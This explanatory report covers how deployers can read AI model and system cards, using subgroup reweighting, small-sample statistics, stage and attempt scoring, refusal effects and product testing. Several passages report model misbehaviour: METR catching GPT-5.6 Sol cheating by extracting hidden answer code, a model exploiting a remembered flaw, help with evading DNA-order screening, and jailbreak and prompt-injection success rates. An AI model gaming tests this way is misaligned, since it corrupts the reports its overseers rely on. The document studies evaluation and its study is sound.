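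The developer's choice of test items determines how much each group counts toward the overall score, and those weights may not match a deployer's mix of customers. A deployer that has the group scores can apply its own weights without running the model. Suppose a model answers 95% of laboratory questions correctly in English and 70% in other languages, and that 90% of the test was in English. The developer would report 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. If only 40% of Pellworth's questions are in English, Pellworth should expect 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%.

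Pellworth couldn't do this with the 92.5% average alone. A model that scored 100% in English and 25% in every other language would have the same average on that test, but would get only 55% of Pellworth's questions right.

The Gender Shades figures show how much the mix of subgroups in a benchmark can affect the overall error rate. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of faces, consisted of 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. With that mix, Microsoft's group error rates would average 2.2%, about a third of the published 6.3%, for the same classifier.

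All of this assumes that each group's score carries over to the deployer's users. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) assume more generally that when a population changes, the mix of some traits may shift, but everything else about people with a given trait stays the same. This assumption probably fails for the IJB-A calculation. Those photos varied more in pose and lighting than official portraits, so the true error rates would probably have been higher for every group.

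Pellworth has similar reasons for caution. A test in Portuguese might consist of carefully translated exam questions, whereas a technician types hurried notes full of local abbreviations. "Other languages" might also mean mostly French in the test and mostly Vietnamese among the customers. The 80% is a better guess than 92.5%, but it is still a guess about people nobody tested. (For misuse the method fails altogether, since the harm depends on a few attackers and not on the average user.)

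The right weights depend on the measure. For accuracy, each group can be weighted by its share of all test items. A false negative rate covers only the items whose correct answer was yes, so each group has to be weighted by its share of those items.

### Estimates for small groups

Reweighting also makes the score noisier. If the invented language test had 1,000 questions, 900 would be in English and 100 in other languages. The margin of error on the original 92.5% would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. On Pellworth's 80% it would be about 5.4 points, because most of the weight now falls on the 100 questions in other languages. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that this problem is worst where it does the most harm, because minorities are more likely to form the small groups and models tend to perform less consistently on them.

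Combining traits shrinks groups quickly. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give an example with 5,000 hospital patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. With six patients, one different outcome moves an accuracy score by almost 17 percentage points. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, race and gender had fewer than 25 patients. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, so nobody finds out how well the model works for them.

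Chouldechova and Dudík, both at Microsoft Research, developed the alternative with Herlihy and Truong. The usual method scores each group from its own members only. Structured regression lets a small group borrow information from larger groups that share some of its traits. It writes each group's score as an overall level plus a set of adjustments: one for each trait, one for the exact combination of traits, and some for other relevant facts, such as how often those patients had been in hospital. It then chooses the adjustments that make this quantity as small as possible, summed over all groups:

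(estimated score − observed score)² ÷ variance, plus λ × the total size of the adjustments

Dividing by the variance makes a noisy score from six patients count for much less than a steady one from 600. The number λ controls how heavily the model penalizes adjustments. If λ is zero, each group's estimate is its own observed score, noise included, and if λ is very large, the adjustments vanish and every group gets the same estimate. The researchers pick a value in between by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 then draws mostly on the data for women, Hispanic patients and patients over 80.

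To test the method against known answers, Herlihy and colleagues used records from 130 American hospitals to train a simple model that predicted which diabetes patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They treated the 73,988 admissions not used for training as the whole population, drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it, and compared each method's estimates with the true group scores. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the usual method, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An alternative Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

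Two much older statistical techniques, James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimation, did about as well. They also pull extreme scores towards the average, and they need little more than each group's score, its size and an estimate of the variance. A deployer could try them on a published table if the developer included the group sizes.

In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in the false negative rate, the share of returning patients that the model failed to flag. They attribute this to small samples and explicitly decline to treat it as evidence that the model served everyone equally. The same caution applies when a system card reports "no significant difference between groups."

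Their second experiment used 4,282 recordings that earlier researchers had run through speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Black men had the highest word error rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women. But the recordings came from only 105 people. When the team treated every recording as independent, race and gender in combination seemed to have an effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the evidence for this combined effect disappeared, but the separate effects remained. A language benchmark made up of a hundred questions, each worded fifty ways, likewise has far fewer independent data points than test items.

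By borrowing information from related groups, structured regression moved the error rates of the best- and worst-served groups in the speech data towards the middle. It could therefore understate a real gap for a group that is unlike the groups it is related to. The method has been tested only in these two trials. A deployer would be better off with both the smoothed estimate and the raw score, including the number of cases behind the raw score.

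Van Breugel and colleagues instead create more test cases. They train a generative model on the real test data, use it to produce synthetic members of the small group, and score the model being tested on those. Repeating this with several generators gives a range for the result. In their experiments, the synthetic cases usually gave better estimates for small groups than the real data alone. However, they worked mainly with tabular data such as census records, and a generator trained on only a few members of a group may produce synthetic members that don't resemble real people.

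### What general-purpose model reports contain

The documents that developers now publish with chatbots and agents share a name with the 2019 proposal but contain much less of this material. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each on seven topics from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

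Two of the topics concern groups of people. "Bias" covers stereotypes and how a model represents people, and "performance disparity" covers whether it works better for some people than others. The table gives average scores for developers' own reports and the number of third-party evaluations of performance disparity the team found.

| Developer | Bias, own reports | Performance disparity, own reports | Third-party evaluations of disparity |
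|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.00 | 8 |
| Google | 1.80 | 1.20 | 35 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 59 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 76 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 | 22 |

The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean that the model treats people unequally. Part of the gap between developers' and third parties' scores probably arises because the team searched for outside papers by topic. A paper that ignored a topic would rarely have entered the sample, while a release report that ignored it scored zero. Even so, performance disparity, the topic deployers most need for reweighting, had the largest gap of any topic in the team's statistical comparison.

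Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined. Their clearest case is Meta, which scored 3 for bias on OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3, 0 for the next two releases and 1 for Llama 4. The trend across all developers is less steady. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, but only 11 models came out in the third quarter, too few to show a recovery.

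One developer told the team that their company considers bias to a reasonable extent but plays it down in the current political climate, and that evaluations tend to happen when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. This suggests deployers have some influence, since a large customer that asks for results by language gives the developer a commercial reason to produce them.

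Anthropic's recent cards show what a bias section now typically contains at one large developer. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a test of political bias and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people leaves the answer open. Anthropic kept both for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by June it had added a test of election integrity. In September it described Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on bias and integrity, slightly more even-handed on political prompts, and slightly lower on election integrity, though that difference was within the margin of error.

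These tests are useful, but they measure something other than group performance. The question-answering benchmark, like the toxicity card, concerns the people in the text, and political even-handedness concerns how a model treats opposing views. Fortune (2025) reported that in a comparison Anthropic ran in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A deployer could use those figures to compare products, but not to learn whether conservative and progressive users get equally accurate answers about their tax returns. The figures also may not apply to the deployer's own product. Many deployers write their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and Anthropic found that this prompt can make a substantial difference to how even-handed Claude is.

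Language gets somewhat more attention. Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4.5 included MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated into many languages, and the Opus 4.6 card has a section on whether the model is factually honest in different languages. Tests like these can give a deployer scores by group if the developer reports each language separately. Like any other aggregate, an average across languages hides the differences between them, so Pellworth could not tell whether Vietnamese was near the top or the bottom.

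The most common omission is a table showing how well the model does the same task for different groups of people, with the number of cases in each row. Outside researchers supply some of this information, but mostly for well-known models. Reuel and colleagues found 227 third-party evaluations of performance disparity for models from North America and 28 for models from East Asia, and they warn that models for less widely used languages get far less scrutiny.

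### Defining groups for an open-ended model

Some of this reporting is thin because it is hard to choose the groups for a general-purpose model, which is a better excuse than politics. Gender Shades tested a narrow task in which every photo had one accepted label and an error affected the person in the photo. A general-purpose model has no single task, so before anyone can report results by group, they have to decide which people they mean. When a manager asks a chatbot to compare two job applicants, the groups could be managers, applicants, or people mentioned in the applicants' letters, and each choice leads to a different test.

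The developer also doesn't know most of the uses. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that bias is very contextual and that some kinds have no evaluations. The researchers partly agree. They consider bias tests on a model alone a useful rough guide, but note that testing a finished application requires knowledge of its setting that the model's developer often lacks. A hospital that uses a model to sort referrals knows which groups of patients it serves and how a wrong answer could harm them, and in some regulated uses the law calls for figures for such groups.

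Even with a fixed task, reporting by subgroup requires knowing who belongs to which group, and a typed question rarely reveals the writer's age or sex. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people choose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions, and advise consulting privacy and legal experts before inferring group membership. Herlihy and colleagues add that guessing it from proxies can put members of already marginalised groups at risk. Subgroup reporting can also spread the data too thinly. Testing the 32 groups in the hospital data on ten tasks in ten languages would produce 3,200 scores, most of them based on a handful of cases.

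Splitting results by language or task avoids much of this trouble, because both are visible in the request. A split by task can already change a decision. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, but only about 40% fewer biology blocks. Pellworth's technicians ask almost entirely about biology, so the 40% figure is the relevant one. However, it comes from people using Anthropic's own apps, who may phrase their questions quite differently from a technician asking about a dead cell culture.

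When a developer can't test some groups, it can follow the example of the smile card, which lists the factors that probably matter next to the ones tested and explains the difference. A single line in a system card could list dialect, age and writing in a second language as untested. Pellworth would then know to try a few hundred real questions from its Portuguese customers before it relied on the English score.

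## What a single score hides

A dangerous-capability score is also an average, but over tasks and attempts instead of people. Testers have to decide which tasks to include and how many of each, how the model gives its answers, how hard to push for its best performance, how many attempts it gets, and which safeguards stay on. They also decide what counts as success and whose results to compare the model's with. Some of these choices can change a score by more than a new generation of models does.

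### Two models that both score 50%

Suppose testers divide a harmful project into four stages and write 20 test items for each. They try the items on two models, Steady and Patchy. Both models and all their results are invented.

| Model | Planning | Materials | Production | Release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Patchy | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 40 of 80 |

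A system card that gave only the total would report 50% for each. Now suppose an attacker needs the model's help at all four stages, and that success at one stage makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of finishing the project is then the four success rates multiplied together:

Steady: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0625, or about 6%

Patchy: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0023, or about 0.2%

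Steady is nearly 28 times as likely to get this attacker to the end. But Patchy would be much more useful to an attacker who needs help only with planning, because it gets 95% of the planning items right, compared with Steady's 50%. Someone who already has a laboratory and trained staff might need only that help.

The multiplication depends heavily on the assumption that success at one stage is independent of success at the others. Items at different stages might belong to the same 20 projects, some of them easier than others. If Steady's ten successes at every stage all came from the same ten projects, it would finish half of the projects rather than 6%. Patchy could finish at most 5% under any assumption, because it solves only one item in 20 at production and at release. The weakest necessary stage limits how many projects a model can finish, but testers would have to run whole projects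 to find out how close it gets to that limit.

Real results can be almost as uneven. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests by Irregular, a security company, in which Astra solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges. Its average success rate was 100% in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion. Astra also solved 86 (38%) of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware. It had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class.

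The mix of tasks also affects what a total mostly measures. On Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's test of breaking into software like that in its internal systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets: four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. The total of 45.5% mostly reflects performance on file parsers, because most of the targets were file parsers.

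### Splitting a score makes it noisier

Stage scores, like scores for small groups of people, rest on fewer items than the total. The cost shows up in the confidence interval, which ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, describes as the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the evaluation with different but similar questions. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that gets 87 right may look better, but the two intervals overlap and the difference could be luck. (If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can detect smaller differences than this.)

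The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the same range. For a success rate p on n items, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 successes out of 80, the interval is about 39% to 61%. For 10 out of 20, it widens to between 30% and 70%, so a reader who asked for Steady's planning score would get a number that could mean fairly weak or fairly strong.

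Patchy's scores are uncertain too. A result of 1 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 24%. If the true rate were 24% at both production and release, Patchy's chance of finishing the project would be about 5%, close to Steady's 6%. Both scores would have to be low by chance for that to be true, so Steady is probably still well ahead, but the factor of 28 is unreliable.

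To make each stage score as precise as the original total, testers would need 80 items per stage, or 320 altogether. In biology, experts have to write the items. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions based on 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs wrote from their own laboratory work. Developers can at least publish the number of items behind each score so that readers can calculate the intervals.

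### Repeated attempts

A score based on one attempt per task can badly understate what a patient user could get. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker using Patchy who could try each stage 20 times before moving on would therefore have a 64% chance at production, the same at release, and near certainty at the other two stages. The chance of finishing all four would be about 41%. With Steady it would be almost 100%, so Steady's advantage shrinks from nearly 28 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1.

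However, the attacker has to be able to tell which attempt worked. In hacking, it is often easy to see whether an exploit got into the target and to try again if it didn't. In biology, a faulty laboratory protocol may take weeks to fail, and a novice may not know why it failed. Scores that count the best of many attempts are therefore easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology.

Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong will score 50% whether it has one attempt or 20. To recognise such a model, readers need both its average success rate and the share of tasks it solved at least once. Irregular reported both for a test of long attack scenarios, in which Astra solved nine of ten at least once and had an average success rate of 59%.

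Testers who run a question several times also have to choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model answers correctly in three attempts out of ten and gives the same wrong answer in the other seven. It scores 30% if the testers average the attempts, 100% if they require only one correct answer, and 0% if they take its most common answer.

### Safeguards and tools

Safeguards alone can have a large effect on a model's score. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (trained parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. The table compares the two models on OpenAI's 60-question tacit-knowledge test, where the threshold is 80%. OpenAI scored the most common answer from 32 attempts at each question.

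| Model | Refusal rate | Correct | Correct, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

The same weights produced four scores, two below the threshold and two above it. Counting refusals as correct puts Astra ahead. The 78.3% score is probably the best guide to what the weights can do on these questions, but it may be too low because GPT-Rosalind-6 also refused some of them. With only 60 questions, the 95% interval for that score runs from 66% to 87%, which includes the threshold.

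The tools a model can use also affect its score. OpenAI also corrected Astra's score on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very specialised knowledge, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reported that Astra had web search during the test but the models in the comparison did not. Other parts of the set-up make less difference than expected. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model scored about 68% on the same test whether or not it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Testers can't easily know in advance which details matter, so they need to describe the set-up even when it made no difference.

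Safeguards can also change after launch, as Anthropic's biology filters for Fable 5 did. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a 542-prompt test that measures which biology requests models refuse. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

### The virology test in two formats

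A test's answer format can hide progress completely. In its April 2025 card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format that requires every correct answer, which OpenAI went on to use for Astra. When SecureBio tested the two earlier models in this format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

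Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated. Guessing and elimination help a model more when it needs only one answer. With four statements, a blind guess has a one in four chance of picking the single right answer, but only about a one in 16 chance of picking the full set of true statements. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

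Both models are long out of date. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra does about as well on a newer, more shortcut-resistant version of the test as on the original. Its lead over human experts is therefore unlikely to come mainly from clever guessing.

### What counts as success

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, although both test exploit-writing. The scoring rules explain some of the gap. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice on the target. In ExploitGym, an AI judge also has to confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw. The run in which Astra exploited a remembered flaw instead of its assigned one would have failed that check. But ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, so the scoring rules probably don't explain the whole gap.

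Partial refusals are also hard to score. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but still helped evade the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio thought the substitution reduced the direct risk but warned that the help could still be applied to harmful sequences. Scorers might reasonably disagree about whether to count such a response as a refusal or a success.

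METR (2026) met a much larger version of this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

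| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of these methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every case as a failure may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success treats finding a leaked answer as equal to doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks in its set were 16 hours or longer to begin with, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

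METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so it did not have to choose between 11 and 270 hours. The conclusion is reasonable, but a reader could not have reached it from the time horizon.

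### Comparisons with experts

A score can look routine or alarming depending on the baseline. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's chemistry and biology results with those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each test, which looks like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues then added human experts' scores. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

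The chart also overstates how well Gemini did compared with the experts on the virology test, because the experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one. Readers could not correct for this using Google's report, which left out the human scores.

Reed and colleagues compared Google's report with two others from spring 2025, OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4. Only Google's gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human baseline that the other two included.

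### Ordinary users and attackers

Average scores work fairly well for ordinary users. Pellworth's technicians ask thousands of questions, so the assistant's accuracy on similar questions is a fair predictor of how often it will help them. *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments), lists mean accuracy as a suitable measure of typical performance and worst-case statistics as a suitable measure of risk.

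An attacker looks for the place where the model helps most, or where the safeguards are weakest, and keeps going back to it rather than asking a representative sample of questions. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of hazardous requests in each of nine languages and 60% in a tenth. It blocks 95% on average, but an attacker who discovers the weak language will get 40% of his requests through.

For misuse, the highest success rate among the available routes matters more than the average, because an attacker who can choose between routes will take the best one. This is consistent with Patchy's low chance of finishing, since the weakest stage still limits any route that requires every stage. A tester assessing misuse should therefore estimate the chance of completing each route and report the highest estimate.

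OpenAI's card for Astra uses both approaches. In one test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI reports the worst case, so Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attack. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports the average rate per query at which the model resists, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the new rate, if attacks are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 19% chance of getting through at least once. At the earlier rate, the chance would have been about 98%. The improvement is large by either measure, but the 99.79% figure understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

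The highest score can also mislead, because it is partly luck. Suppose testers try 20 routes with 20 items each, and the model's true success rate is 50% on all of them. The best route will typically score about 70%. Testers can check for this by running new items on that route.

### When one number is enough

A low enough overall score can rule out a high score on any one stage of a test. If a stage makes up a share w of the items and the overall score is A, the score for that stage cannot be higher than A ÷ w. With four equal stages, an overall score of 50% could include perfect scores on one or even two stages, but if the overall score is 5%, the score on any stage cannot be above 20%.

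Reed and colleagues describe human expert performance as a natural limit for ruling out risk. Suppose a small model gets 5% on the 322-question virology test, where experts average about 22%. Its 95% interval would be roughly 3% to 8%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to luck. A deployer worried about virology would learn little more from a breakdown of the score.

But the testers must have removed the model's refusals and made a serious effort to get it to perform well. The score must also allow for as many attempts as an attacker would realistically make. Otherwise, a 5% success rate on a single attempt could mean a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

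Scoring below the threshold also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. Astra scored 0.0% on the protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, far below the 30% threshold. Picking one of the five candidates at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so Astra's zero may reflect how it approached the question more than what it knew about proteins.

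Developers of leading models can no longer make much use of the expert limit in biology. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any individual human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. A low score on those tests can still show that a small or specialised model falls short of an expert, but developers can't use them to show this for a model like Sol.

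## What a deployer can decide from published results

By the time a deployer reads a system card, the developer has usually released the model, and an attacker can often buy the same access. The deployer is mainly responsible for what its own product adds. Pellworth would add a laboratory assistant, customers it may not have checked, and perhaps a tool that orders supplies.

The table sets out Pellworth's decisions and how far current model reports help with them.

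| Decision | What Pellworth needs to know | Do reports supply it? | What Pellworth can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the model | Accuracy on technicians' questions in each language, and how often filters block them | Partly. Overall scores are common, scores by language less so, and block rates go out of date | Draw up a shortlist, then try real questions |
| Who gets access | What a customer could get through Pellworth but not from the developer | Mostly. Reports usually describe the safeguards on each version | Accept ordinary customers with standard safeguards, and verify laboratories before offering looser ones |
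| Which tools to connect | What each tool adds to the model's abilities, and how often hidden instructions take control of it | Partly. Some reports give attack success rates, but few test the same tools | Start with search, and require a person to approve orders |
| Which filters and monitoring to add | Which harmful requests get through, and in which languages | Partly. Results are often averages for the developer's own set-up | Keep logs, and add a filter where the developer's doesn't apply |
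| When to review | Which version is running, and when it or its filters change | Rarely. Most reports describe the model at release | Review after any known change and at fixed intervals |

Access matters most for misuse. If Pellworth buys a model with standard safeguards, an attacker who signs up as a technician gains little over going straight to the developer, unless Pellworth's tools or instructions make the model more helpful. But if OpenAI approves Pellworth for GPT-Rosalind-6, its less restricted biology model, and Pellworth then accepts anyone with a credit card, attackers can use Pellworth to get around OpenAI's checks. Pellworth can see this from a description of the two versions, without a virology score.

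### Relying on the developer's finding

The least demanding view is that a deployer can rely on the developer's threshold finding and built-in safeguards, and a small company might reasonably wonder what it could add to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes close to this view. OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and says it has tailored safeguards to each model "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks."

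A deployer such as Pellworth could often add very little to what the developer already does. The developer has tested versions of the model that Pellworth can't get, and it sees traffic from many customers. It might notice someone spreading a suspicious project over several accounts when Pellworth would see only one of them. If Pellworth offers plain text answers through the developer's interface, a second biology filter might catch few attackers while annoying many technicians.

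However, OpenAI's conclusion is about whether its own safeguards are good enough for release. It doesn't cover an ordering tool that Pellworth builds later, or whether the assistant gives a Portuguese technician the right incubation temperature.

Safeguards that run on the developer's servers may also be missing when a deployer hosts the model itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems.

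### Results by task and condition

Some researchers want published results to be detailed enough for deployers to act on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the test, the failures it found, or the attacks that make the model less safe. CSIS wants dangerous-capability tests to record how much human work an attacker would still need to do and which physical obstacles would remain.

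The gpt-oss card shows how such detail can help. OpenAI gives scores in 14 languages on professionally translated exam questions. At the highest of three reasoning settings, the larger model averaged 81.3%, with 85.3% in Portuguese and 62.4% in Yoruba. At the lowest setting, the Portuguese score fell by about 5 points and the Yoruba score by almost 13. Pellworth could reasonably try the model in Portuguese, hold back in Yoruba, and avoid the lowest setting for languages in which the model is weaker. Pellworth would learn nothing about Vietnamese, because the table doesn't include it.

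The same card compares how well models follow a deployer's standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, gpt-oss-120b followed them 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini, although the two models resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. OpenAI warns that developers may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks in gpt-oss by writing instructions against them. If Pellworth hosted this model, it would know to put a filter outside the model instead of relying on the system prompt.

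One option for deployers is gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies text under a policy the deployer writes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform it on complex risks.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports an attack success rate that can help a deployer decide which tools to give a model. It is the card for a compressed version of an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026 to run agents on consumer hardware. The rate was 28.4% on Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents. Pellworth shouldn't let such a model read suppliers' web pages and then place orders by itself.

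A more detailed capability score is harder for a deployer to act on. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives results for a larger model with and without a mode that reasons much more intensively. With the mode on, the model's score rose from 87.3% to 93.7% on a test of laboratory protocols and from 55.7% to 60.9% on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, but fell from 54.4% to 52.0% on a molecular biology test. The mode affects the scores, but Pellworth can't decide from them whether to offer it to customers. A breakdown is most useful to a deployer when it separates things the deployer can change, such as the language, the reasoning setting or the filter. A misuse score is rarely enough on its own, because the deployer must also judge who the attackers are.

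### Testing the finished system

Meta's card supports a third view, that no document can replace testing the finished product. Meta strongly recommends adding safeguards suited to the use, and advises deployers to build evaluation sets for their own applications. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which copies the card for the full-precision model, includes Meta's advice that developers do their own safety testing in the languages they plan to support, and recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions. NVIDIA's card for the same model, *Muse Glimmer*, explains that testing can't cover every deployment. CSIS recommends that government agencies go further and require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs from the companies that sell them frontier systems.

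This advice is right, even though it is convenient for developers because it leaves customers with more of the work and perhaps more of the blame. Meta can't test Pellworth's combination of model, instructions, protocol library and ordering tool before Pellworth has built it.

Pellworth could take 300 real questions from technicians and have its two former technicians mark the answers. It could also count how many harmless questions the filters block, and hide instructions in a fake supplier's page to see whether the assistant follows them. Pellworth could run these tests with very little knowledge of biological weapons.

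They would find common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If none of the 300 answers contained a dangerous mistake, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 1%. If technicians ask 5,000 questions a month, that could still mean 50 dangerous mistakes. Pellworth would need monitoring after launch as well as a test before it.

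A deployer can also get its own test wrong. Meta warns that a popular program for running Muse Glimmer divides the available context, the amount of text the model can handle at once, among parallel requests. Meta's example command sets aside 131,072 tokens (words or parts of words) for four requests, so each gets only 32,768. When the model runs out of room, it gives no answer and the program reports no error. In a test, this looks like a wrong answer, so Pellworth might reject a good model.

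Pellworth would still depend on the developer or an outside evaluator for tests of the underlying model's dangerous capabilities. It could use any detailed results they publish to choose what to test in its own product.

### When published results stop applying

Published results also go out of date when a model changes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change, including changes to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Deployers could use much the same list to judge whether published results still apply to the model they are using.

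Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data had this effect, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to similar evidence about well-meaning users. If Pellworth fine-tuned a model on its archive of answered questions, the published refusal rate would no longer be reliable, although the model's knowledge of virology might barely change. The safeguard results in a system card can therefore go out of date much sooner than the capability results.

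A deployer may also inherit someone else's fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose in any standard way which other models were used to train a model, for example by generating its training data. Someone who downloads a modified model may not be able to tell where its refusal behavior came from, or whether the last person to train it checked that this behavior remained.

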